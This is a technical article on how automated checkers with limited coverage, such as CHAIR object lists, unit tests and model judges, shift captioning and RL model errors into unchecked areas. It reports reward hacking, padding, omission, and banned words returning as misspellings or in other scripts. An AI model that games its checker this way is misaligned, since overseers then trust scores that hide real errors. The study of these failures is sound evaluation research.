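# How automated checkers with limited coverage move model errors to where they do not look

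## What a checker with limited coverage is, and what it means for an error to move

A *checker*, which researchers often call a verifier, is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a model's output. Developers often use checkers to train a model, to filter its output or to steer it while it writes. Each checker catches some errors and misses others. When developers optimize a model against a checker, the model may then make fewer of the errors the checker misses, the same number, or more.

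In an experiment with image captions, errors increased outside the checker's coverage. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) used a fixed list of object names to stop a captioning model from naming things that were not in the picture. Naming an absent object is a *hallucination*, meaning content that a model states without support from its input or from the facts. On 500 images, hallucinated objects on the list fell from 159 to zero, while those not on the list rose from 153 to 210. The captions still improved overall, since the total fell from 312 to 210, but a count of only the listed objects would have shown no hallucinations.

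### Why coverage is always limited

The *coverage* of a checker is the set of errors it can recognise. A *covered error* is in that set, and an *uncovered error* is outside it. The way people build the checker determines how many errors are uncovered.

A list of objects covers only the words on the list. A suite of unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a project that extended the tests of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 80-fold. Measured pass rates dropped by up to 28.9% because the added tests caught mistakes that the original ones had missed. A classifier that learned from labelled examples, such as a toxicity filter, covers whatever resembles those examples, and nobody can say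 in advance exactly where that coverage ends.

Strict checkers have gaps too. Gupta and Joshi mention a checker of mathematical answers that accepts any answer that is off by one when the correct value is 10,000 or more. They also point out that Lean, a language in which a computer verifies proofs step by step, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. Lean cannot check whether that statement captures the problem the statement's author had in mind.

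*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) makes a more general argument. It describes the quality of an output as N separate dimensions, of which an evaluation can measure only K, with K smaller than N. Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen as models get more tools, because tools can fail in combination, and ten tools make 45 pairs while twenty make 190. If the resources for checking grow more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the fraction of dimensions covered shrinks toward zero. This assumes that each dimension needs its own check, which takes some minimum amount of resources. One test of the final result might catch faults from many pairs at once, so the fraction could shrink more slowly than the theorem implies. The claim that K stays below N is much harder to dispute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues,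 2026) reaches the same conclusion by describing every evaluator as a form of compression. Compression loses information, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score.

Many checkers give one verdict on a whole output. An *accepted error* is a wrong output that the checker passes, also called a false positive of the checker. The *blind-spot rate* is the fraction of wrong outputs that the checker accepts. It differs from the fraction of accepted outputs that are wrong, which also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a checker passes every correct answer and 20% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the model is right 10% of the time, about 64% of the accepted answers are wrong, even if the blind-spot rate is still 20%. For such a checker, if α is the fraction of answers that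 are correct and ε is the blind-spot rate, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong is (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε).

Checkers also reject correct outputs. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers of mathematical answers do this more often than they accept wrong ones. Rejecting a correct output mostly deprives the model of useful feedback, whereas accepting a wrong one rewards the model for the error.

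### How pressure reaches the model

*Optimization pressure* is anything that favours outputs the checker accepts. It can affect the model's training, the choice among finished outputs, or the writing of an output.

In reinforcement learning from automatic rewards, the model writes several responses to the same prompt and the checker gives each a reward, often just 1 or 0. The training algorithm makes the rewarded responses more probable and the others less probable. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the checker accepts two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25, and each accepted response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If one of the two accepted responses is an error, it gets the same +1.73 as the correct one. *Verifier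 Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) states formally that training maximizes the probability of acceptance, regardless of how that probability is divided between correct responses and accepted errors.

Selection does not change the model. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more pressure. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a threshold for such methods, beyond which more pressure lowers the true quality of the chosen output even as its score keeps rising. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues asked human experts to re-mark mathematical solutions that a checker had accepted. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions wrong where the model had needed two attempts to get one accepted, 35% where it had needed three or four, and 49% where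 it had needed five to eight. These figures probably include correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which the paper treats as lucky guesses. The problems that took more attempts were also harder, and the formula above predicts that errors make up a larger share of accepted solutions where correct answers are rare. The rise is therefore not evidence that the model had begun to make more errors.

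Blocking acts while the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) tests two kinds of blocking on the game of Taboo, in which a player must describe a word without using certain others. One kind sets the probability of the forbidden tokens to zero from the start. The other lets the model write until it completes a forbidden word, then goes back to the first token of that word, rules the token out at that position and resumes. Either way, the model has to find another wording. Taboo requires this, but in a caption, another wording for an object that is not in the picture is still a hallucination, and the checker's list may not include the new wording.

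*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score while setting back the intended goal or failing to advance it. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces to Charles Goodhart's 1975 remark that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. A rise in errors that the checker does not cover is not always reward hacking, because the total number of errors can fall at the same time, as the captions show.

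### Four outcomes

When pressure from a checker works, the errors it covers become rarer. Its effects on everything else vary, and more than one of the following can happen in the same system.

Errors may go down everywhere, including where the checker does not look. This should happen when covered and uncovered errors share a cause. For example, a model that learns to rely more on the picture should name fewer absent objects of every kind. Criminologists have long studied a similar question, whether policing one street drives crime to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that, according to their research, crime usually does not move, and neighbouring areas are at least as likely to benefit as to see more crime. This result does not carry over to models, but it is a good reason not to assume that their errors move.

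*Residue* consists of uncovered errors that were already there and remain. Their share of all errors rises, but their number does not. In a case Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs pass. This inflated the training reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change, and the wrong programs that passed became no more common over 800 training steps.

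*Displacement* is a rise in errors the checker does not cover, caused by optimizing against the checker. A claim of displacement has to show both that these errors rose compared with the same system before the optimization and that the optimization caused the rise.

*Omission* means avoiding a covered error by saying or doing less, which also loses correct content. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model that learned from a score based on surface features of legal writing. The model became always non-committal, while its answers grew wordier and contained more citations and jargon. The paper proves that this is the best policy under such a score when there is no penalty for abstaining. Output length is therefore a poor test for omission. Omission and displacement can also occur together. The captioning model that named more unlisted absent objects also named 14% fewer objects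 that were in the picture.

To illustrate these outcomes, suppose a model makes 50 covered errors, 50 uncovered errors and 400 correct statements on a fixed set of inputs. Developers then optimize it against the checker, and covered errors fall to 5.

| | Covered errors | Uncovered errors | Correct statements | Uncovered share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 400 | 50% |
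| Errors removed everywhere | 5 | 20 | 400 | 80% |
| Residue | 5 | 50 | 400 | 91% |
| Displacement | 5 | 70 | 400 | 93% |
| Omission | 5 | 50 | 300 | 91% |

The uncovered share in the last column rises steeply in every case, including the one where the model makes 30 fewer uncovered errors than before, so the rise does not show that errors have moved. A statement such as "nine in ten of the remaining errors are of a kind the checker cannot detect" is as consistent with a thoroughly successful clean-up as with displacement. To tell the two apart, we need the error counts before and after, measured on the same inputs.

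A falling share of errors among accepted responses can also mislead. Say a checker used to accept 40 responses in 100, of which 10 were wrong, and after training it accepts 80, of which 16 are wrong. The share has dropped from 25% to 20%, but the model now produces more accepted errors. Moya and colleagues therefore set out to reduce the probability of accepted errors rather than their share.

### The displacement ratio

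To compare cases of different sizes it helps to have one number. The *displacement ratio* is the rise in uncovered errors divided by the fall in covered errors:

displacement ratio = (uncovered after − uncovered before) / (covered before − covered after)

In the displacement row of the table, the ratio is 20/45, or about 0.44, so the model makes about 44 new uncovered errors for every 100 covered errors removed. A ratio of zero means the number of uncovered errors has not changed, which leaves only residue. A negative ratio means uncovered errors have fallen too. If the ratio is above 1, the model makes more errors in total than it did before the attempt to improve it.

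The ratio is this reference's own measure, but other fields use similar ratios. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. Criminologists use a related measure, the weighted displacement quotient. For this quotient, *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* treats displacement as a possible effect of the intervention only if crime fell in the target area. The same condition applies here, so the ratio has no useful meaning if covered errors did not fall.

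The ratio also gives a trivial slip the same weight as a dangerous error, and it ignores omissions, so a model that produced no output would score very well. Because it only counts errors, a ratio of 0.44 does not mean that 44 particular errors changed form. Showing that requires comparing the outputs one by one.

### What a claim of displacement needs

A claim of displacement needs a comparison, and it needs a judge whose coverage is wider than the checker's.

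For this comparison, Guerette's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* provides a design from crime research that measures the target area, a buffer zone around it and a separate control area, each before and after the intervention. For a model, covered errors correspond to the target area and uncovered errors to the buffer zone. The control is the same model without the pressure, or with equal training against a better checker. A single measurement afterwards can show only how large the blind spot is. The extended HumanEval tests provide this kind of evidence. They exposed wrong programs that the original tests accept, but they don't show whether training on the original tests would make such programs more common.

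The need for a wider judge follows from a proof by Moya and colleagues. They show that the complete record of a training run, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, has the same distribution whether all the accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, because the checker gives the same verdicts in both cases. A monitor that uses only this record therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, even with more verdicts from the same checker. Telling them apart requires information from outside the record.

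It can come from a *held-out checker*, which is used only for measurement and not for training or selection, or from an *audit*, which establishes the true correctness of a sample of outputs by a method independent of the checker. Held-out checkers take less effort than audits, but they also miss some errors. On the hardest group of problems in the study by Rao and colleagues, human experts judged 49% of the accepted solutions wrong, while one language model acting as judge found 24.4% wrong and another found 12.6%. Adding more judges of the same sort may not help much, since Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, are worth about two independent votes.

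The clearest evidence comes from settings where a program can compute the correct answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to explain the decisions of access-control rules. For each of 124,416 possible situations, a program could work out exactly which facts had settled the decision. One training run used a flawed checker and another used the exact one, and the exact checker gave every response in both runs a true score. With the flawed checker, the training score ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact checker, from the same starting point and for the same 150 steps, raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The second run shows that this kind of training does not by itself lower the true score.

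## Image captions checked against a fixed list of objects

No program can reliably identify everything in a photograph, so researchers count hallucinations in captions using photographs whose objects people have already labelled. Those labels cover a fixed set of object types. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used such labels to create a score called CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Papers such as *VIGOR* (2026) still report their main results on it, so in practice a method that lowers CHAIR counts as progress.

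### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR recognises 80 types of object, which come from MS COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. A script splits the caption into words, makes plurals singular and looks each word up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. Extra rules handle two-word names, so "hot dog" does not count as a dog. The script treats an object as hallucinated if it is in neither the photograph's labels nor the captions people wrote for it. Rohrbach and colleagues use both sources because the label "dining table" leaves out many things that people call a table, and people rarely mention everything in view.

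The score has two versions, one for objects and one for captions:

CHAIRi = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

One captioning model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph without a bench. The script finds a person, a cell phone and a bench in the caption. One of the three is not in the picture, so CHAIRi is 0.33, and CHAIRs is 1 because this single caption contains a hallucination. A second model's caption mentioned the phone but no bench, and scored zero on both. CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles those written by people, was higher for the caption with the bench, at 0.87 compared with 0.54.

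Suppose the first model had given the woman a guitar instead of a bench. "Guitar" is not on the list, so the script would find only two objects, both real, and the caption would score zero. A model can also improve its CHAIR score by naming no objects at all, as *OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### What CHAIR misses and miscounts

Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *ALOHa*, measured how much CHAIR's fixed list misses. Their alternative score, also called ALOHa, uses a language model to pick out the objects in a caption. It then compares each one, by similarity of meaning, with the objects that people described or that a detection program found in the picture. They tested both scores on HAT, a set of captions in which experts had marked the hallucinations. When a caption contained a hallucination, CHAIR identified something the experts had marked 6.7% of the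 time and ALOHa 20.3%. The paper reports this difference of 13.6 percentage points as ALOHa finding 13.6% more hallucinated objects. Both figures are low partly because HAT also includes wrong verbs and relations.

Petryk and colleagues replaced correct objects with wrong ones in captions from nocaps, a collection with many objects beyond COCO's 80. CHAIR located 14.4% of the wrong objects and ALOHa located 45.2%. On a similar test built only from COCO objects, CHAIR located 79% and ALOHa 40%. CHAIR is therefore good at catching wrong objects that are on its list, and its weakness is mainly limited coverage.

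CHAIR also counts errors where there are none. It counts the colour in "an orange cat" as a fruit, which happens often enough that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed "orange" before their analysis in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. It also reduces "seated" to "seat", which it counts as a chair.

Wang and Lai examined 440 hallucinations that CHAIR had counted in 500 captions by Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight vision-language model. They found that 127 were misreadings of this sort, including 80 in which CHAIR counted the colour orange as the fruit. For the other 313, they had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the photographs in two separate passes. Both passes found the object absent in only 58 cases, or 13% of the original 440. In another 114, the word meant something else, as when CHAIR counted the "vessel" in "vessel sink" as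 a boat. In 74 more, the object was in the picture or was a borderline member of its category.

Such false alarms matter once somebody optimizes against the score. CLOSE is Wang and Lai's method for removing hallucinations. At its strictest setting, CHAIR still counted 137 hallucinations in the same model's captions, and the two passes agreed on none of them. Lowering the raw score further would mostly teach the model to avoid words like "orange" and "seated".

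### Longer lists, and a checker without one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a longer list in *AMBER*. They collected 1,004 photographs and annotated the visible objects in each, including the carpet and the floor, which gave 337 types of object. A program extracts the nouns from a caption and discards any that are not on the list. This step is meant to remove words such as "picture" and "distance", but it also removes any hallucinated object that the list lacks. AMBER's version of CHAIR is the fraction of the remaining nouns that the annotators did not find in the picture. AMBER adds a score called Cover, the fraction of the annotated objects that the caption mentions. A fall in Cover can show that captions are leaving objects out.

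Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, checked captions without a fixed list of objects. To build their benchmark, OpenCHAIR, they used a language model to write about 5,000 captions with varied objects and an image generator to make a picture for each, then discarded the 3% of pairs that did not match. To score a captioning model, a program extracts the concrete nouns from the model's caption of one of these pictures. A language model then checks each object against the caption used to generate the picture, to determine whether the object belongs in the picture.

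OpenCHAIR covers about 2,400 types of object. It also avoids an error that CHAIR makes because its synonym list groups "goose" and "duck" under "bird": CHAIR accepts a caption that mentions a duck when the picture shows a goose. Ben-Kish and colleagues checked over 400 of each score's decisions by hand. Balanced accuracy, which gives real and hallucinated objects equal weight, was between 0.93 and 0.95 for OpenCHAIR and between 0.77 and 0.90 for CHAIR, depending on the captioning model. However, OpenCHAIR may wrongly count an object as a hallucination, because its pictures are generated from captions and can contain things those captions don't mention.

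Ben-Kish and colleagues used both scores to test TLC-A, an earlier method that targets the objects on CHAIR's list, which covers fewer objects than OpenCHAIR. With the captioning model BLIP, TLC-A lowered CHAIRs from 3.5% to 2.8%, while the OpenCHAIR rate stayed at 19.2%. With BLIP-2, CHAIRs fell from 2.6% to 2.0% and OpenCHAIR stayed at 17.0%. This looks like residue, meaning errors that the method left in place. The comparison is loose, because the two scores use different pictures and both are rates, which can stay level while the number of errors changes.

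### How CLOSE refuses a word

CLOSE applies much more pressure than that. It leaves the model's weights alone and intervenes while the model writes:

1. The model writes until it completes a word for a listed object that it has not yet named in this caption.
2. CLOSE shows the same model only the image and asks whether the object is in it. Models often get this right about objects they have just invented. Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older model, answered no for 44% to 62% of their own hallucinations, depending on the model and the set of images.
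3. CLOSE combines the probability of a "yes" with a second score, which it computes from the model's internal activations, and ranks the result against those of earlier objects. It refuses the riskiest fraction, q. If q is 35%, it refuses about 35 in every 100 listed objects, however many of them are wrong.
4. After a refusal, CLOSE removes the text from the first token of the word onward, bans all the listed spellings of that object and lets the model continue from there.
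5. If it has to step in again in the same sentence, it goes back to the start of the noun phrase and also bans the token with which the phrase began. At the fifth time it ends the sentence early or deletes it.

A further component, the recognition table, looks for refused objects under other names and sends the model back in the same way.

In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-VL-8B described a small black appliance on a kitchen counter as possibly a coffee maker or toaster. CLOSE rejected the toaster, then an oven and a microwave, before the model settled on a blender. The picture contains neither a coffee maker nor a blender, but COCO's list has no entry for either. The official count therefore fell from one hallucination to none, although the caption named two absent objects both before and after the change.

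This happens partly because of where CLOSE returns the model. At that point the sentence already reads "possibly a coffee maker or", and the most natural continuation is another appliance. Going back further allows a different continuation. In a test on 100 COCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a version that only went back to the refused word left 40 hallucinated objects from the list, compared with nine for the full method. That version also lacked the fluency check and some of the deletions, so the distance may not explain the whole difference.

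### Counting the errors on and off the list

To find out how often errors moved to objects outside the list, Wang and Lai took 500 AMBER images that they had not used to develop the method. Qwen3-VL-8B captioned them three times: on its own, with CLOSE checking AMBER's official list, and with CLOSE checking a much longer list. In both runs with CLOSE, q was 35%.

Wang and Lai pooled all the nouns from the three sets of captions, paired each with its image, removed duplicates and shuffled the resulting 9,403 items. Two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 then checked each image for the named object. The runs did not rely on any object list and were not told which set an item came from. An item counted as a hallucination only if both runs judged the object absent, and as a real object only if both judged it present. Both runs gave a definite verdict on 7,389 items and agreed on 96% of those.

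| | Listed hallucinations | Unlisted hallucinations | Listed real objects | Unlisted real objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without CLOSE | 159 | 153 | 2,778 | 2,972 |
| Official list | 0 | 210 | 2,002 | 2,938 |
| Longer list | 2 | 7 | 2,311 | 2,035 |

Before any intervention, nearly half of the hallucinations were outside AMBER's list of 337 objects. When CLOSE checked only that list, unlisted hallucinations rose by 57 (95% interval 29 to 85). The displacement ratio is 57/159, or about 0.36. Dividing the ends of that interval by 159 gives a range of roughly 0.18 to 0.53.

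The total number of unlisted nouns, real and hallucinated, barely changed (from 3,125 to 3,148), but the error rate among them rose from 4.9% to 6.7%.

This is the cleanest measurement of displacement among the cases here. The model and the images were the same with and without CLOSE. The model always chose the most probable token that CLOSE allowed, so random sampling cannot explain the difference. The judges assessed every noun, including those the checker ignored.

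The ratio still needs careful reading, because most of what CLOSE removed was correct. Only 5.4% of the listed objects in the original captions were hallucinations, but the setting required CLOSE to refuse about 35%. The captions lost 776 real listed objects along with the 159 hallucinations. Each refusal made the model write something else, so some of the 57 additional errors may have replaced true statements. There were about six additional errors for every 100 of the 935 listed objects lost.

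### How refused objects come back

The blender was a different object from the toaster. Often, though, the model names the same object again in a form that the ban does not match. Wang and Lai found synonyms and more specific names, and also stranger forms:

- misspellings and invented compounds, such as "banannas" and "desklamp"
- split words and derived forms, such as "hand bag" and "cellular device"
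- words joined by punctuation, such as "toilet.paper"
- other languages and scripts, such as "melón", or "teddy" followed by the Chinese word for bear

At first, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a refused object in Chinese in 83 of its 1,004 AMBER captions. Wang and Lai then banned tokens with non-English letters after the first refusal in an image, which brought the number to zero. Foreign words in plain Latin letters, such as the French "urinoir" for a urinal, still appeared about once in a thousand captions.

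Banning a word lowers the probability of certain token sequences but leaves the model's tendency to mention the object largely unchanged, so the next most probable sequence may be a misspelling of the same word. This can happen without any intention to deceive. In one caption, LLaVA-1.5-7B replaced a refused "bowl" with "bowel" and later wrote "bowels".

The recognition table stops most of these forms. Across four groups of 100 development images, it cut the number of captions that brought back a refused object from 49 to five. The table was also on during the 500-image test, so the rise of 57 probably consists largely of other objects, like the blender, rather than rewordings of refused ones. Without the table, the rise might well have been larger.

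The table is designed to allow more general words. If CLOSE rejects "toaster", the model can still write "appliance", since blocking such words would remove many correct descriptions. A more general word is sometimes the best outcome because it can make a false statement true.

### How far the finding reaches

With the official list, total hallucinations fell by about a third, but AMBER's own score improved far more. By that score, the share of captions with a hallucination fell from 60.1% to 8.3% on all 1,004 images at the same setting. The captions also named fewer real objects, down from 5,750 to 4,940 on the 500 images, so the share of wrong nouns fell only from 5.1% to 4.1%.

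Results are less uniform on another 100 AMBER images, which Wang and Lai used during development. A single judge labelled the nouns in these captions. In the table, the number of listed hallucinations is the total minus the unlisted ones.

| Model and share refused | Listed | Unlisted | Total | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, none | 57 | 18 | 75 | |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 30% | 4 | 25 | 29 | 0.13 |
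| LLaVA-1.5-7B, 40% | 3 | 33 | 36 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, none | 38 | 47 | 85 | |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 20% | 5 | 53 | 58 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, 35% | 0 | 49 | 49 | 0.05 |

For LLaVA, unlisted hallucinations rose with the pressure, from 18 to 25 and then to 33. For Qwen, the rise was slight and did not grow with the pressure. The same model at the same setting gave a ratio of 0.36 on the 500 new images and 0.05 here. With counts this small, chance could explain much of that gap. Wang and Lai had also revised the recognition table after studying errors on development images, which may have made the table more effective on those images. The larger test deserves more weight, but its ratio of 0.36 is an estimate for one model at one setting and could be quite different elsewhere.

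A common defence of fixed lists is that comparisons between methods remain valid because every method faces the same metric. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) makes this argument while acknowledging that CHAIR does not count objects outside its 80 categories. The argument holds if the methods affect listed and unlisted objects alike, but in the LLaVA rows CLOSE does not. Refusing 40% rather than 30% reduces listed hallucinations from four to three but increases total hallucinations from 29 to 36. A fixed list can therefore reverse a ranking, although these counts are small.

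Many methods that lower CHAIR do not target particular words. In *AdaIAT*, for example, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) increase the weight that a model gives to the text it has already written, and report a 35.8% fall in CHAIRs for LLaVA-1.5. Such a change acts on listed and unlisted objects in the same way, so there is less reason to expect errors to move off the list, although CHAIR alone cannot confirm that they don't. Captions can still get worse in other ways. CHAIR does not penalize repetition, and Zhong and colleagues found that earlier methods, which increase the weight of the image instead, made captions more repetitive as CHAIR fell.

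CLOSE also applies pressure only by blocking during generation. Ben-Kish and colleagues' method, MOCHa, instead trains the captioner on a reward, which changes the model itself. We cannot tell from the CLOSE experiment whether this kind of training would move errors in the same way.

Both judges were runs of the same Claude model, so they may share mistakes that cannot be seen from their 96% agreement. Ordinary mistakes would affect all three sets of captions, and the judges could not favour one set because they did not know which set an item came from. The results could still be biased if the replacement words were of a kind that Claude wrongly judges absent more often than other words. The 2,014 items without two definite verdicts are another possible source of error. Having people judge a sample would settle both points.

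### What a much longer list changes

For the third set of captions, Wang and Lai built a list from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings. They began with its 55,191 single-word nouns and kept the 21,451 that mainly name concrete things, such as artifacts, animals, food and parts of plants. CLOSE checked these together with AMBER's official vocabulary. Hallucinations fell from 312 to nine, and those not on AMBER's list fell from 153 to seven.

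The longer list reduced the number of real objects in the captions to 4,346, 24% fewer than in the original captions and 12% fewer than with the official list. However, the captions lost fewer real objects per net hallucination removed, about 4.6 compared with about 7.9 for the official list, where new errors cancelled part of the gain. The longer list also takes more computation. For LLaVA-1.5-7B with q at 30%, it raised the number of questions per image from 4.6 to 6.9.

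On the 100 development images, every version of CLOSE had a lower F1 score than the original captions. F1 combines the accuracy and completeness of the named objects. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 85.3 to 78.9 with the official list and to 75.5 with the longer one, both at 35%. The original captions may be better for someone who wants a full description, but someone who cannot see the picture and needs to trust each object in the caption may prefer the shorter ones.

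The longer list also worked on pictures from a different source, 100 scene photographs from the benchmark MMBench. It reduced hallucinations from 77 to three, and the captions again mentioned 24% fewer real objects. Wang and Lai did not run the official list on these photographs, so they did not measure displacement a second time.

Because the judges examined every noun, the total of nine also limits how many errors can have moved to nouns outside the longer list, but not how many there are in numbers, positions or actions, which neither the checker nor the judges counted. In another of the paper's examples, CLOSE rejected a handbag that LLaVA-1.5-7B had described on a restaurant floor. The new text described bottles scattered around the table, although only one is visible. A check of which objects are present misses this error because the picture does contain a bottle.

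## Captions and X-ray reports trained on partial scores

A model trained on a reward has more ways to avoid a penalty than one whose words CLOSE blocks. It can write less, write more vaguely, or add statements that are hard to fault. The last of these is *padding*, content that raises the score without making the output more useful. Studies that trained models to write captions and chest X-ray reports have found omission and padding more often than displacement, partly because few of them counted the errors their reward ignored.

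### Accuracy at the cost of detail

MOCHa, a 2023 training method by Ben-Kish and colleagues, combines two rewards. The fidelity reward is 1 − 2*p*, where *p* is a language model's estimate of the probability that a caption contradicts the captions people wrote for the same picture. A vague caption contradicts almost nothing, so it gets nearly the full reward. The adequacy reward is BERTScore, which measures how similar in meaning the caption's words are to those of the human captions. MOCHa averages the two rewards and subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model.

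Ben-Kish and colleagues also trained the captioning model BLIP-Large with parts of this reward removed:

| Reward | Captions with a hallucination (CHAIR) | Hallucinated objects (OpenCHAIR) | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 3.5% | 27.0% | 138.4 |
| Fidelity only | 2.3% | 25.7% | 132.9 |
| Adequacy only | 4.4% | 26.7% | 142.3 |
| Both | 3.1% | 25.9% | 139.6 |
| Both, without the drift penalty | 1.9% | 24.1% | 98.9 |

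The OpenCHAIR rates in this experiment are higher than the 19.2% in the paper's main comparison, so only the differences within the table are informative.

When the model was trained on fidelity alone, hallucinations became rarer by both CHAIR's fixed list and OpenCHAIR's much wider one, so there is no sign that errors moved to where CHAIR doesn't look. Instead, the captions began to omit details. For a picture of a car with surfboards in a field, the model wrote that spectators could enjoy "the old fashions of the fifties".

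Rewarding adequacy alone had the opposite effect, raising the share of captions with a listed hallucination from 3.5% to 4.4%. An invented object lowers a similarity score only slightly if the rest of the caption matches. This looks more like displacement, because a fault that the reward did not check for directly became more common than in the original model. However, the OpenCHAIR rate fell slightly, so the rise was not general.

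Combining the rewards kept the detail but only a third of the improvement on CHAIR. The combination also depended on the drift penalty. Without the penalty, "a painting of oranges and a silver pitcher on a table" became "a painting of some items". BERTScore fell from 0.68 to 0.62 in that run, although it made up half of the reward. Fidelity was apparently easier to improve than adequacy.

### One overall score for a long caption

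Unlike BLIP, which writes a single short sentence, newer models write captions of 200 words or more, and developers often have another model grade the whole text. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) tested this kind of grading on Qwen3-VL-32B, which had first learned to write long captions from examples. During training, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored each caption from 0 to 10. It was instructed to consider how much of the picture the caption covered, but to penalize hallucination more than omission.

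Hallucinations fell quickly, but the captions became much shorter and missed more facts. The effect was stronger when the judge had only the picture and no reference caption. On Capability, a benchmark of detailed captioning, the average score fell from 69.5 to 67.9 with a reference caption and to 65.8 without one. The score for stating the number of objects fell from 44.1 to 37.0 with a reference and to 31.1 without one. These drops reflect omission, even though the judge's instructions covered omissions. A single score does not show which fault lowered it, and leaving out a doubtful detail was apparently the easier way to raise it.

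*ClaimDiff-RL* replaces the overall score with a count of specific differences:

1. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption and lists the points on which they differ, such as the colour of an awning or the number of chairs.
2. It checks each point against the picture. Either caption may be right, or both, or neither.
3. It records each caption's errors and their severity. By default, a matter of style has a weight of 1, an omission 1.25 and a false statement 1.6.
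4. A formula turns these weights into a reward.

In the simpler version, the reward is

reward = 1 − (total weight of the caption's errors) / (1.6 × number of differences)

If the judge finds five differences and the caption has one false statement and one omission, the errors weigh 2.85 out of a possible 8 and the reward is about 0.64. A second version, the relative reward, subtracts the reference caption's error weight from the model's. This favours captions that state more, since the model gains when it gets something right that the reference got wrong.

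The study tested the relative reward on 160 pictures with human-written reference captions. Gemini counted the errors in the trained models' captions. The table shows the average number of errors per caption for three sets of weights.

| Weights (style, omission, false statement) | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

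The formula divides by the largest weight, so the penalty for a false statement is the same in every row. The penalty for an omission equals it in the first row, but is 78% as large in the second and 75% as large in the third. From the first row to the last, captions had about one more missing fact for every two fewer hallucinations. Each row is a separately trained model, so these figures show how the reward trades one fault for the other, not how a model changed from before training.

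The default relative reward improved the Capability average from 69.5 to 71.5, but it still allowed hedging with phrases such as "possibly" or "might be". An extra penalty for hedging reduced such phrases from 1.75 to 0.89 per 100 words.

The reward misses mistakes that both captions make, because the judge has no difference to examine. This could easily happen, since Gemini wrote the reference captions used in training and also judged the results. Gemini also found fewer errors when it had no human captions for comparison. In one model's captions for the 160 pictures, it found 0.97 hallucinations and 0.44 missing facts per caption without the human captions, compared with 1.52 and 0.80 with them. Three human experts agreed with 87% of about 300 of Gemini's decisions, but they reviewed errors it had reported, so their agreement is weak evidence about the errors it missed.

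### Captioners that do well on different benchmarks

A captioner can also look better or worse depending on which benchmark its developers choose. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) compares captioners on three benchmarks. DCScore measures how correct and complete a caption is. CaptionQA gives a language model the caption without the picture and counts how many questions it can answer. CapArena compares captions in pairs and tends to favour fluent ones.

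All the captioners in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. CapRL, an earlier method, uses a reward close to what CaptionQA measures, which is how well a language model can answer questions from the caption alone. RubiCap scores captions on criteria that several models write for each picture. BalCapRL combines rewards for precision (the fraction of the caption's statements that are correct), recall (the fraction of a reference caption's statements that it includes) and writing quality. The last four rows come from a separate experiment that gave these three rewards equal weight and then removed one at a time.

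| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| Equal weights | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Without the writing reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |
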